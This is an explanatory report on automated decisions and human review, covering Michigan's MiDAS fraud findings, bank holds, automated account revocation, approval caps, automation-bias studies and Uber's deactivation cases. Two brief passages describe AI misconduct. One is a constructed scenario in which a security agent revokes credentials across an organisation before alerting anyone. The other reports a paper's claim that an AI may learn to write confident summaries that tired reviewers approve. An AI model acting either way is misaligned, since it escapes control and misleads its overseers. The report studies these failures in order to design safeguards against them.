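The process often began by comparing the wages employers reported each quarter with the earnings claimants declared each week. The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, alleged that MiDAS spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. Suppose a woman earned $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and truthfully declared no earnings while claiming benefits for the remaining eight. MiDAS would divide her $6,500 by 13, credit her with $500 every week, and treat all eight declarations as suspect.

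In a later ruling, *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the same court (the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan) described the next steps. MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. If she didn't answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, the system found that she had intentionally deceived the agency. Certain answers led to the same finding, even if she also stated that she hadn't meant to give false information. The form didn't explain the suspicion or warn that not responding would count as fraud.

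The system then issued notices, usually after an overnight decision. A claimant who didn't appeal within 30 days received a demand for payment, and collection began if she didn't pay. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named claimant in the lawsuit, faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. She had deleted some of the agency's emails and left letters in her online account unread, so the system wasn't the only reason she didn't respond, but not reading a letter is very weak evidence of fraud.

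A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have an examiner review the software's recommendations. Its plan would have required a manager's approval whenever an examiner disagreed with the software, which would have made agreeing easier. The agency instead fully automated many cases. In others, staff nominally reviewed the case but applied the same decision rules as the software, which required a finding of fraud if the claimant hadn't replied.

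It can be hard to establish whether a person was involved. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the record marked the steps as "batch", the label for automatic changes, and they happened within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

### What the state's reviews found

The 93% error rate mentioned earlier comes from an early batch of cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency, working with the US Department of Labor, had re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965. The agency's final review, finished in August 2017, covered more cases and found a lower error rate.

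| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Early batch of computer-only findings | 22,427 | 93% |
| All computer-only findings without an appeal | 40,195 | 85% |
| Findings referred to an investigator, without an appeal | 22,589 | 44% |
| Whole final review | 62,784 | 70% |

The last three rows come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), except the 70%, which is the overall rate reported in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). If the final review included the early batch, about 74% of the remaining computer-only findings were wrong. A fairer comparison between software alone and software with an investigator therefore uses 85% instead of 93% for software alone, against 44% with an investigator.

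Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites a February 2016 state audit in which only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so the appeal results don't give an error rate for all findings. According to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), auditors also concluded in April 2016 that the state unemployment agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people.

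The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they shouldn't have but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, the wages belonged to weeks outside the claim. The agency had an interest in presenting its mistakes this way, but if it was right, MiDAS often found a real overpayment and then classified it as fraud, with no means of determining what the claimant had intended. A mismatch in wages can justify questioning a claimant, and perhaps requesting repayment, but an accusation of fraud requires evidence about the person's state of mind.

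### How the litigation ended

The agency switched off automated fraud findings in August 2015. In a federal settlement announced in February 2017, it agreed to suspend collections and review past findings. Michigan also passed a law against basing fraud findings solely on mismatches identified by a computer.

Compensation took much longer. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court considered the case of Grant Bauserman, from whom the agency had demanded $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website, but it took his tax refund in June 2015, before resolving the protest. The agency cancelled its findings that September, three weeks after he sued, and returned his money. The court ruled that people in his position could claim damages from the state for being deprived of property without a fair process.

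The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued. An earlier ruling on deadlines had excluded anyone from whom the agency first took money before 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). In *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, Carr (2024) reports that about 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people the system had wrongly accused shared the money. That is roughly $6,700 each, before any legal fees. Others had received refunds, but Carr notes that many families had lost homes or gone bankrupt by then.

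Claimants who sued individual officials did worse. Chief Judge Sutton (2023), in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, wrote for a federal appeals court that the four remaining claimants had not shown a violation of any clearly established law, so two agency supervisors were entitled to judgment. The lower court had already refused to let the case proceed as a class action. The ruling concerned what these officials could have known the law required and didn't endorse the system.

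Returning decisions to staff didn't solve the agency's problems. Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reports more than $245 million in payments on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022. Delays also hurt claimants. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, state auditors found that in December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had not paid claims in nearly 80% of them. Some of those claimants were surely fraudulent, but the honest ones didn't know when they would get a decision, and if none came, they were no better off than if an automated system had wrongly denied their claims.

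### A short hold on as little as possible

A bank can act as quickly as it would with an automatic freeze and avoid most of this harm by using a hold that expires unless a person extends it. Software should place the hold immediately and restrict only what is under suspicion. If that is a single payment, the rest of the account should keep working. The software should block all outgoing payments only when there are signs that someone else controls the account, and even then the account should still be able to receive wages and benefits.

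If a hold on a suspicious payment ends before anyone has decided whether it is fraudulent, the bank can refuse the payment, because the money stays with the customer and she can try again. A hold on the whole account should lapse unless a reviewer has examined the case and recorded a reason to extend it, because otherwise the bank could keep people from their money just because it is short of staff.

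A day may be long enough to hold a payment, and two or three days to freeze an account, though these figures are judgements rather than findings. Regulations that took effect in the United Kingdom in October 2024 let banks delay an outgoing payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits how long a bank can investigate a reported error. The bank must finish within 10 business days, or within 45 calendar days (90 for some transactions) if it provisionally credits the disputed amount by the tenth business day. The provisional credit makes a bank that wants more time bear some of the cost of waiting, and the same principle would suit holds.

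If thieves learn that account holds lapse after two days, they can generate more suspicious activity than the bank can review in that time, so that some holds expire unreviewed. The bank should therefore review the accounts with the most money at risk first. It should also plan for surges in advance, for example by arranging to borrow staff from other departments.

### Reasons and proof of identity

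The customer should hear about the hold immediately, through contact details that were on file before the suspicious activity. The message should name the payment or event, when the hold will end and how to end it sooner. It needn't reveal the exact rule or score, because that would help thieves avoid detection. Laws against money laundering sometimes forbid a bank to tell a customer what it suspects, but a specialist should decide those cases, and they don't justify silence towards other customers.

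A quick identity check improves service and also determines how many people the bank must employ. Suppose a surge brings 2,000 holds a day and 8% of them are correct, the share calculated earlier for a detector where fraud is rare. Suppose also that one thief in ten passes the identity check. Five reviewers who spend six minutes on each case can handle 400 cases a day.

| Honest customers who clear themselves | Cases left each day | Backlog after ten days |
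|---|---|---|
| None, because there is no check | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| 50% | 1,064 | 6,640 |
| 90% | 328 | None |

If 90% of honest customers passed the check, the five reviewers could keep up with a surge that would otherwise need 25 people, but if only half passed, they would fall further behind every day. The check can't be too easy, because thieves who pass would commit 16 frauds a day, costing the bank $8,000 at $500 each. U.S. Bank's 50% failure rate included an unknown number of impostors, but a bank that sees a rate that high should find out at once how many of the failures are honest people with a blurred photograph.

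Customers need more than one way to pass the bank's checks. Someone without a smartphone should be able to show her documents at a branch, and the bank should never make her depend on another organisation that can't answer the phone. The bank should record that she has passed, so that the same signal doesn't trigger another hold the next morning.

Proof of identity can show that the account holder is asking for the payment, but not whether a criminal has tricked her into making it. It also can't show whether she is telling the truth when she denies making a withdrawal. In these cases a bank needs the slower evidence that Bank of America stopped collecting, such as where the withdrawal was made, the camera footage and a conversation with the customer.

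### A person before a closure or an accusation

A hold must not turn into a closure or an accusation just because time has passed. MiDAS treated a missed deadline as proof of intent, but a customer may not reply because she has moved, is in hospital or thinks the message is a scam. Before the bank closes her account, rejects her theft report as fraudulent or passes her name to a fraud database, a reviewer should examine evidence beyond the original flag and be free to disagree with it. The bank should also tell her what the evidence is and let her answer it. In some places she has a legal right to have a person involved. Even where she doesn't, the bank has a practical reason to involve one, because a false accusation is much harder to undo than a hold.

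The same applies to claims that the bank has already paid. If a new filter flags some old refunds as possibly fraudulent, it can produce a list for investigators, but it shouldn't take money back. These cases have no urgency to justify the harm, and the bank may be reversing a decision that a person made with better evidence.

### Money to live on

Even a correct process takes time, and a customer may need to buy food before it ends. The bank can let her withdraw a small amount while the account is on hold. If it allows $300 on each of 1,000 held accounts and thieves control 80 of them, thieves can take at most $24,000, while the 920 honest customers can withdraw up to $276,000. The allowance is worth its cost if it spares each honest customer an average of about $26 of harm, which is less than many late fees.

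The trade-off looks worse when fraud is common. If half of the held accounts were fraudulent, thieves could take $150,000, or $300 for every honest customer helped. Criminals might also open accounts under stolen names just to collect the allowance, as they did to collect benefits in 2020. The bank could then limit the allowance to payments that are useless to a thief, such as rent or electricity bills, and only to a landlord or company the customer has paid before. New customers have no payment history, so their accounts should be among the first that a reviewer checks.

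## Revoking access at machine speed

A bank can hold a suspicious payment and send it later, but an employer can't take back files that an intruder has already copied. Suppose someone has stolen an accountant's login and is downloading payroll records at two in the morning. Software that detects the download can cut off the account in seconds, while an on-call analyst may take half an hour to wake up, log in and read the alert.

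SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* summarises a 2026 report in which the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes, compared with 285 a year earlier. If software detects such an intruder after an hour and an analyst responds 30 minutes later, the copying will have been under way for 18 minutes. The figures come from Palo Alto Networks, which sells automated defences. Its announcement, *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity*, applies the 72 minutes only to the fastest attacks, but an organisation can't know in advance that its intruder will be slower.

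The difficulty is that software able to cut off one account in a second can usually cut off 10,000 almost as quickly.

### Moving the human decision earlier

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes that people decide before an emergency which actions the software may take without further approval. A supervisor can still stop the software while it acts, and every pre-authorised action must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Any other action waits for approval, and if it can't wait, the software has no power to take it. The organisation therefore accepts that it will sometimes respond too late to a large attack. Ghanem argues for this arrangement but doesn't support it with an experiment.

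*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) borrows a similar idea from the rules for self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only in specified conditions. Its limits specify which accounts and machines the software may act on, when it may act, how sensitive the data involved may be, and which responses it may use. In the paper's example, software may isolate a test machine without human approval, but two people must approve action against the accounts that run live systems. The limits forbid the software to revoke credentials across the whole organisation. An organisation should also specify how many accounts the software may affect and how long each restriction lasts.

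The type of action and the number of accounts involved both affect whether it can be reversed. If an administrator needs two minutes to check and restore an account, 50 accounts take less than two hours, but 10,000 take 333 hours. Ending a session only makes the user log in again, and a suspended account works as soon as someone lifts the suspension. Cancelling passwords and second factors is much slower to reverse because every employee then needs new ones.

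A time limit on suspensions keeps employees from staying locked out because someone forgot to restore their access, but it could also let an intruder back in. When a suspension expires, the account should reopen only to someone who passes a new identity check, preferably with a security key, a small physical device that a remote attacker is unlikely to have.

Products that revoke access automatically are already on sale. Microsoft says automatic attack disruption, a feature of its Defender software, can suspend a compromised account or stop a suspicious device from communicating. Microsoft explains elsewhere that staff can later release the account or device by choosing "Undo" in the software's history.

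Buyers still need to check what each setting permits. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* lists several "semi" automation levels for devices, one of which requires approval for all remediation. But according to a separate Microsoft page, the semi level lets attack disruption act without manual approval. A manager who chose it to keep a person in charge could be wrong about whether the system would wait for approval.

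### The Entra lockout of April 2025

In April 2025, administrators at many organisations found that Microsoft Entra ID, the service that checks their employees' logins, was blocking people who had done nothing unusual. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) reproduces the fullest explanation, a statement that Microsoft's support staff sent to customers. The statement concerns refresh tokens, which let an app stay logged in without asking for the password again.

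On Friday 18 April, Microsoft noticed that its internal logs contained some users' short-lived refresh tokens, when they should have contained only information about the tokens. Microsoft corrected the logging and cancelled the tokens as a precaution. In the process, it accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have been compromised. It said it had no indication that anyone had gained unauthorised access to the tokens. SOCRadar, a security company, describes the cancellation as accidental, but Microsoft described only the alerts that way.

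Microsoft's statement dates the alerts to between 4 and 9 a.m. UTC on Sunday 20 April. But Office 365 for IT Pros found in its own audit log that a component called MACE Credential Revocation had appeared on Saturday 19 April and cancelled the author's tokens within moments. Many administrators blamed this component, which was new to them. Microsoft's statement doesn't mention it, though the component could have carried out the cancellation.

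TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* quotes an administrator who saw about half a dozen accounts go from no risk to high risk at once. The users had little in common, none had a suspicious login, and all had a second factor. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* reports that the lockout also hit people who sign in without a password, who should have been in little danger from a leaked one. Microsoft's service health page showed nothing. One user heard that the cause was a regional outage, although nobody had reported one.

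Administrators could restore access by marking users as safe after checking that the time of the risk rating matched the incident. They could also reset the passwords, as Office 365 for IT Pros did through the self-service tool. Microsoft told TechRadar that it had "mitigated the issue" and notified all affected customers, without saying how many people had lost access.

An alert locks someone out only if a rule acts on it. One administrator received an error code for a conditional access policy, a customer's own rule about who may sign in. This suggests that some customers had set Entra to block anyone with a high risk rating. Those customers couldn't have prevented Microsoft's mistake. A cap on how many accounts one type of alert may block would have limited the lockouts where a large share of staff were affected, though it wouldn't have helped an organisation that lost six accounts.

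### A constructed lockout, step by step

Kang and colleagues constructed a scenario in which the software does far more damage. It isn't a reported incident, and they didn't test their safeguards in a working security team.

An organisation's employees log in with codes from an app. The app and the login server each calculate the code from a shared secret and the current time, so the codes match only if the two clocks roughly agree. Maintenance then puts the clocks out of sync, and correct codes fail. A security agent detects the burst of failed logins and classifies it as credential stuffing, in which criminals try stolen passwords. It revokes credentials across the organisation before alerting a person.

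A signal that maintenance was under way or that the clocks disagreed could have stopped this at the first step, because the agent's limits would then have restricted it to giving advice or switched it off. But an attacker could exploit this by waiting for scheduled maintenance or setting the signal himself. The signal should therefore block only organisation-wide measures, so that the agent can still suspend a single account that is copying payroll records.

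The agent could also have looked for a second kind of evidence. Kang and colleagues describe another scenario, in which software mistakes an approved file transfer for ransomware, and recommend requiring two independent signs of an attack before the software acts. For failed logins, the second sign could be an unfamiliar device. Criminals who try stolen passwords mostly use devices the organisation has never seen, while employees with a faulty clock use their own devices.

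Next, the agent should have tried milder measures. Kang and colleagues list several, including slowing down login attempts, blocking their source, and asking for additional proof of identity. Slowing down logins would have delayed employees by a few minutes. Asking for another code from the same app would have failed, so the extra proof has to be something that doesn't depend on the clock.

If the agent had revoked credentials anyway, a cap would have stopped it after the first few dozen accounts, though those employees would still have lost access. A cap works even if nobody foresaw clock drift, which makes it the most useful protection against faults nobody has thought of.

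The last barrier would have been approval by two people. Kang and colleagues would require consent from both the security team's supervisor and the person responsible for the organisation's accounts, who is more likely to know about the maintenance. If both look only at the agent's summary, they may make the same mistake, so one of them should check the login system directly.

### The price of two-person approval

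Requiring two people to approve an action also protects against someone who takes control of the security tools. On 11 March 2026, a cyberattack affected the Microsoft systems of Stryker, a medical technology company, according to AABB's *CISA Urges Stronger Endpoint Security Controls Following Cyberattack on Stryker* (2026). The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes that the attackers appear to have erased devices around the world with the legitimate remote-wipe function of Intune, Microsoft's device-management tool. A week later CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advised organisations to require a second administrator's approval for high-impact actions such as wiping a device.

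If a tool can revoke everyone's access, an intruder who takes over one administrator's account could use the tool to lock out the whole organisation, including the people who would stop him. With two-person approval he needs a second account, which is harder but not impossible to get.

The drawback of requiring two approvals is delay. If each person on call has a 90% chance of answering within half an hour, the chance that two people both do so is only 81%. With three people on call, any two of whom may approve, the chance rises to 97%. These figures hold only if absences are unrelated, which they may not be on a public holiday. A small firm that can't keep three people on call will have to rely more on milder measures and a cap.

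### A cap for an organisation of 10,000 users

The right cap depends on how often large attacks and large false alarms occur, and how much each costs. Suppose an organisation with 10,000 users expects the following:

- ten attacks a year that each compromise 5 accounts
- one attack every two years that compromises 50
- one attack a century that compromises 1,000
- one fault every two years that makes the software suspect all 10,000 accounts

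Suppose also that each compromised account costs $2,000 in stolen data if it stays open until an analyst responds, and that each wrongly suspended account costs $100, or about two hours of an employee's work. The cap is the number of accounts the software may suspend in one incident before it needs approval.

| Cap | Yearly cost of delayed responses | Yearly cost of mistaken lockouts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
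| 0 | $170,000 | $0 | $170,000 |
| 5 | $64,900 | $250 | $65,150 |
| 50 | $19,000 | $2,500 | $21,500 |
| 1,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| None | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

A cap of 50 is the cheapest of these options. Having no cap would cost the organisation more than having a person approve every suspension, because a single fault would cost $1 million.

The organisation can find the best cap by asking whether it is worth adding one more account. Let A be the number of attacks a year that compromise more accounts than the cap, and D the cost of leaving one compromised account open. Let E be the number of false alarms a year that exceed the cap, and L the cost of one mistaken lockout. Raising the cap by one account is worthwhile when:

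A × D > E × L

Just above a cap of 5, the left side is 0.51 × $2,000 = $1,020 and the right side is 0.5 × $100 = $50, so the cap should rise. Just above 50, the left side falls to 0.01 × $2,000 = $20, so the cap should stop at 50. If an attack on 1,000 accounts came more often than once in 40 years, the best cap would be 1,000. Few organisations can estimate the frequency of such a rare event that precisely. They can better estimate the cost of a lockout, which varies a great deal. In a hospital, where a locked-out nurse can't open patient records, the harm might exceed $2,040 per person, and the best cap would fall to 5.

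The calculation treats all accounts alike, although one administrator's account can give an intruder more access than a thousand ordinary accounts. Administrators therefore need a separate, smaller cap. The software might be allowed to suspend two of them at once, but never so many that nobody is left who can reverse the suspensions.

An attacker who knows about the cap could use it up by making 50 innocent accounts look suspicious, then steal data through the fifty-first. The software should therefore reserve part of the cap for accounts with the strongest evidence against them. Once it reaches the cap, it can still slow down downloads or require a security key while it requests approval. The count must also include suspensions by all the organisation's security tools and must not reset every hour, or a persistent fault could suspend 50 people an hour all night.

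### An account the software can't lock

All these limits are software and may fail, so someone must be able to log in when every ordinary administrator is locked out. Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts with full administrative rights. According to its *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*, an organisation without a working emergency account can lose all administrative control and have to wait for Microsoft's support staff to restore it.

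An emergency account must not share the weaknesses of the accounts it backs up. Microsoft advises using a different login method from the one administrators normally use, such as a security key if they use an app. In Kang and colleagues' scenario, the key would still work because it doesn't depend on the clock. Microsoft also advises storing the credentials in separate fireproof safes and making sure that they don't expire and that no automatic clean-up removes them for lack of use.

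The organisation must exempt these accounts from any sign-in policy that could block them, but security software may still block them. Attack disruption has its own list of excluded accounts, and Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* warns that exclusions don't apply to responses triggered by custom detections, which are rules the customer has added. A rule written by one of the organisation's own analysts could therefore block an emergency account that is exempt in both places.

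Microsoft advises against excluding accounts from attack disruption, because the software won't contain an intruder who gets into an excluded account. Emergency accounts are still worth excluding, as long as every use of one immediately alerts several people. An intruder with the right administrative role could also add their own account to the exclusion list, so any change to the list should need two people's approval.

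Microsoft recommends testing emergency accounts at least every 90 days, but a successful login shows only that the account works under normal conditions. A better drill would suspend a few test accounts, bar the usual administrators from helping, and time how long it takes someone to fetch the key from the safe, stop the security software and restore access. If that takes four hours, the organisation shouldn't let the software take any action whose effects it couldn't tolerate for that long.

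## Making human review more than a formality

Some of the actions sorted earlier need a person's approval, and an account freeze should last only if a person extends it. These safeguards depend on that person catching the software's mistakes. Suppose the software wrongly flags 100 customers for fraud. A reviewer who judges every case independently and misses 10% of the mistakes leaves 10 customers harmed. A reviewer who accepts the software's recommendation in 80 cases without reading them, and misses 10% of the mistakes in the other 20, leaves 82 harmed.

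If a reviewer accepts a share u of cases unread, and misses a share m of the mistakes in the cases she reads, the share of wrongly flagged customers who are still harmed is:

u + (1 − u)m

| Who reviews the 100 mistakes | Customers still harmed |
|---|---|
| One reviewer who reads everything and misses 10% | 10 |
| One who accepts 80% unread and misses 10% of the rest | 82 |
| The same reviewer, trained to miss only 5% of the rest | 81 |
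| The same reviewer, if she accepts only 40% unread | 46 |
| Two careful reviewers who work independently | 1 |
| Two reviewers who both skip the same 80 cases | About 80 |

Training the inattentive reviewer better would rescue one more customer, while halving the share of cases she doesn't read would rescue 36 more. A second reviewer helps a great deal if the two work independently, but hardly at all if the same confidently worded summary leads both to skip the same cases.

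A reviewer who reads every file still isn't independent if she sees only the information the software used. Suppose out-of-date addresses caused 30 of the 100 false flags, and her screen shows the same addresses. She will probably confirm all 30. If she does, and also wrongly confirms 10% of the other 70, 37 customers are harmed.

### Experiments on automation bias

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial processes. Mitchell and colleagues summarise her as saying that the more a system can do by itself, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on, which leaves them least prepared to step in when it matters most. Bainbridge argued this point but did not test it in an experiment.

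In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested how people use automated advice in a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), half of the 80 student volunteers had an automated aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. The students who had only their instruments did better. Those with the aid tended to miss events that it did not flag, and sometimes followed its advice when their instruments contradicted it.

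A NASA-funded report, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, compared how people responded to the same events with and without an automated aid. It attributed the missed events to the aid, because people working without one were less prone to miss them. But the aid also modestly improved performance on events where it made no error. A company that tests its reviewers only on typical cases could therefore measure an improvement and overlook how they perform when the software is wrong.

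In another study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation didn't report and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events. If the same is true of fraud teams, training could help reviewers reject a false flag but wouldn't help them notice fraud that the software had let through.

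*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, studied pilots who flew with computerised cockpits. Telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Pilots also tended to remember seeing signals that had not been there. A reviewer can therefore sincerely but mistakenly report that she checked the evidence.

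*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. An average over so many tasks can't predict the result for one fraud queue, but a company can measure the error rates of the software alone, the reviewers alone and the two together to see whether its reviewers remove more of the software's mistakes than they add.

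In Bono's phishing trial, described earlier, professional security analysts who saw the AI agent's verdict also tended to agree with it. Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly, in a position paper of August 2026, that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising AI wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. Their paper reviews other research and reports no new experiment, and part of its evidence comes from programmers' accounts of using coding assistants. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the AI on them, and the AI learns to write smooth, confident summaries that tired people approve.

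Better explanations of the software's decisions would help, but people rarely study explanations closely and may trust the software more because it offers one. A fraud reviewer who reads a fluent paragraph about why an account looks suspicious may feel that she has examined the account itself.

How far these findings apply to support work depends partly on how often the software is right. The flight simulator's aid was usually right, so the students had good reason to trust it. An AI support assistant that prepares account recoveries may also be usually right if most people who ask are honest, and its reviewers may start approving everything. In a queue of mostly false alarms, reviewers may instead miss the rare frauds, like the airport screeners mentioned earlier.

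A student in the simulator could find the right answer by checking the instruments, but a support agent may check everything available and still not know whether she is talking to the owner or a thief. Students in an experiment also don't lose their jobs over a mistake. An agent who expects a reprimand for every thief she lets in may agree with a fraud flag she doubts because agreeing is safer for her. Training about automation bias wouldn't change that incentive.

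### The Uber drivers in Amsterdam

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether there had been real human review of Uber's decisions to deactivate four drivers' accounts. Uber had told the drivers that the reason was fraud and that the decision was final. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the messages to three of them gave no details of the alleged fraud. The drivers argued that software alone had made the decisions, which European data protection law restricts when the consequences are serious.

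Uber replied that the software only applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. Two members of its risk team then made the final decision, and its internal protocols required them to look beyond the software's information. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) gives repeated cancellations within a short time as an example of what the software detected. A driver might have an honest reason for cancelling, such as a warning light in his car, so a reviewer who asked him could learn something that wasn't in the data.

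Uber had given a similar account to a lower court (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The appeal court overturned the lower court's decision on this point, according to Fountain Court Chambers, a group of barristers. For three of the four drivers, the appeal court found that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

The court relied on several gaps in Uber's account. Uber's own privacy statement described these deactivations as automated. The messages to the drivers were too general to show that anyone had considered their particular conduct. The reviewers worked in Kraków, Poland, and the court saw no evidence that they had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a press release from the organisation that brought the case for the drivers, quotes the court's finding that Uber had not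 made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block before deciding.

Someone may still have opened the three drivers' files. The court judged what Uber could demonstrate, and Uber had described a procedure without showing how it affected these decisions. The team's location is also weak evidence by itself, since a reviewer in Kraków can phone a driver in London.

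The fourth driver lost this part of the case because Uber had interviewed him before the deactivation, which the court considered enough to make real human involvement plausible. An interview gives a reviewer a chance to learn something new, but she could hold one and still have no power to change the result. A company would have better evidence of real human involvement if it recorded what each reviewer examined, what the customer said and how often reviews changed the outcome.

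The Amsterdam dispute continued because Uber did not give the drivers the information the court had ordered. In October 2023 a court imposed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023).

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations. The fine stems from a complaint made in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by CNIL, the French authority that cooperated in the case. The Dutch authority found that no human was involved at all when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, or when it temporarily or permanently deactivated them for low customer ratings. The 2023 judgment, by contrast, concerned permanent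 deactivations that Uber said its staff had reviewed.

Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the conduct took place between 2018 and 2022 and that Uber will appeal. Uber says the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, but that figure excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud. An appeal could still reduce or cancel the fine, but a company that relies on short automatic holds should take the case seriously, because even a brief suspension immediately stops a driver's income.

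### Designing the reviewer's job

Uber says it already had protocols instructing reviewers to look beyond the software's information. But reviewers can skip an instruction when the queue is long, so the company also has to change what they see, how much time they have and what happens when they disagree with the software.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before seeing the software's recommendation. In a fraud team, the reviewer would open the case without a score, choose whether to release or block the payment, and give a reason. The system would then show her the score, let her change her answer, and record both her first and final answers. If she nearly always switches to the software's answer, her review adds little.

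Judging a case before seeing the score takes longer, and if the model is more accurate than the reviewer, she may hold on to a wrong first impression. She also knows that the software probably flagged the case, because it is in her queue. The company can make this less certain by mixing in cases that the software passed. In the earlier example with fallible reviewers and 4,000 cases a month, adding 400 cases would take 40 hours at six minutes each. These could also serve as the random checks of low-scoring cases suggested earlier. But a reviewer in a hurry can still enter a guess and change it to match the score once it appears.

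The reviewer also needs evidence from elsewhere to catch mistakes in the software's data. She could call the customer on a number that was on file before the dispute, or ask a shop whether it had shipped the order. If these checks raised the average review from six minutes to twenty, the 4,000 cases would take about 1,333 hours, enough work for nine people instead of three. A company might reserve the checks for closures, accusations and other decisions that do lasting harm. They can also mislead, because a thief may have taken over the phone number, and a customer who doesn't answer may just be at work.

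The staffing plan has to allow for a minimum review time. The lender described earlier gives one reviewer about 300 proposals a day, or 96 seconds each. If a proper check takes six minutes, she can finish at most 80 in eight hours without a break, so the lender needs four reviewers. If it can't hire them, it should narrow the review band or automate fewer harmful actions, because asking one person to work four times as fast would only lead her to approve proposals without reading them.

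A simpler version disables the approval button for two minutes, but this wastes time on obvious cases, and a reviewer can look at something else until the button works again. Even if she spends the two minutes looking at a contradictory document, she may not take it in. Breaks and changes of task may improve her attention more, though they also require more staff.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when cases become more complicated. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without doing the work. A manager can reduce both problems by using the figures to adjust the workload, not to rank employees. Short reviews may also mean someone has become good at easy cases.

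A reviewer needs the authority to overturn the software's decision, and disagreeing shouldn't be harder for her than agreeing. The consultants in Michigan proposed that examiners get a manager's approval whenever they disagreed with the software, which would have made agreeing quicker. A better system requires the same short explanation either way. Mitchell and colleagues also advise removing volume targets and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from an approval. For example, a fraud manager whose bonus depends on preventing losses shouldn't decide whether a freeze was mistaken.

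Reviewers who are free to overturn the software will let some thieves through. At the earlier figures of $500 for a missed fraud and $50 for a wrongful block, one wrongly released fraud cancels the benefit of ten correct releases. Reviewers therefore need to learn how both their releases and their blocks turned out, without being penalized for every honest mistake. A bribed agent could also misuse the power to overturn, so a colleague should check a random selection of decisions. If the colleague checked only disagreements, reviewers would again have a reason to go along with the software.

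Finally, the company can plant test cases with known answers, which Mitchell and colleagues call "canaries". A reviewer who misses 10% of mistakes should catch about 18 out of 20 planted errors, while one who accepts 80% of recommendations unread should catch about 4. Twenty cases a month are enough to tell these two reviewers apart and take only two hours of each reviewer's time, but they are too few to measure small differences well. A reviewer whose true miss rate is 10% will miss at least four out of 20 about 13% of the time by chance, so a manager shouldn't discipline her over one poor month.

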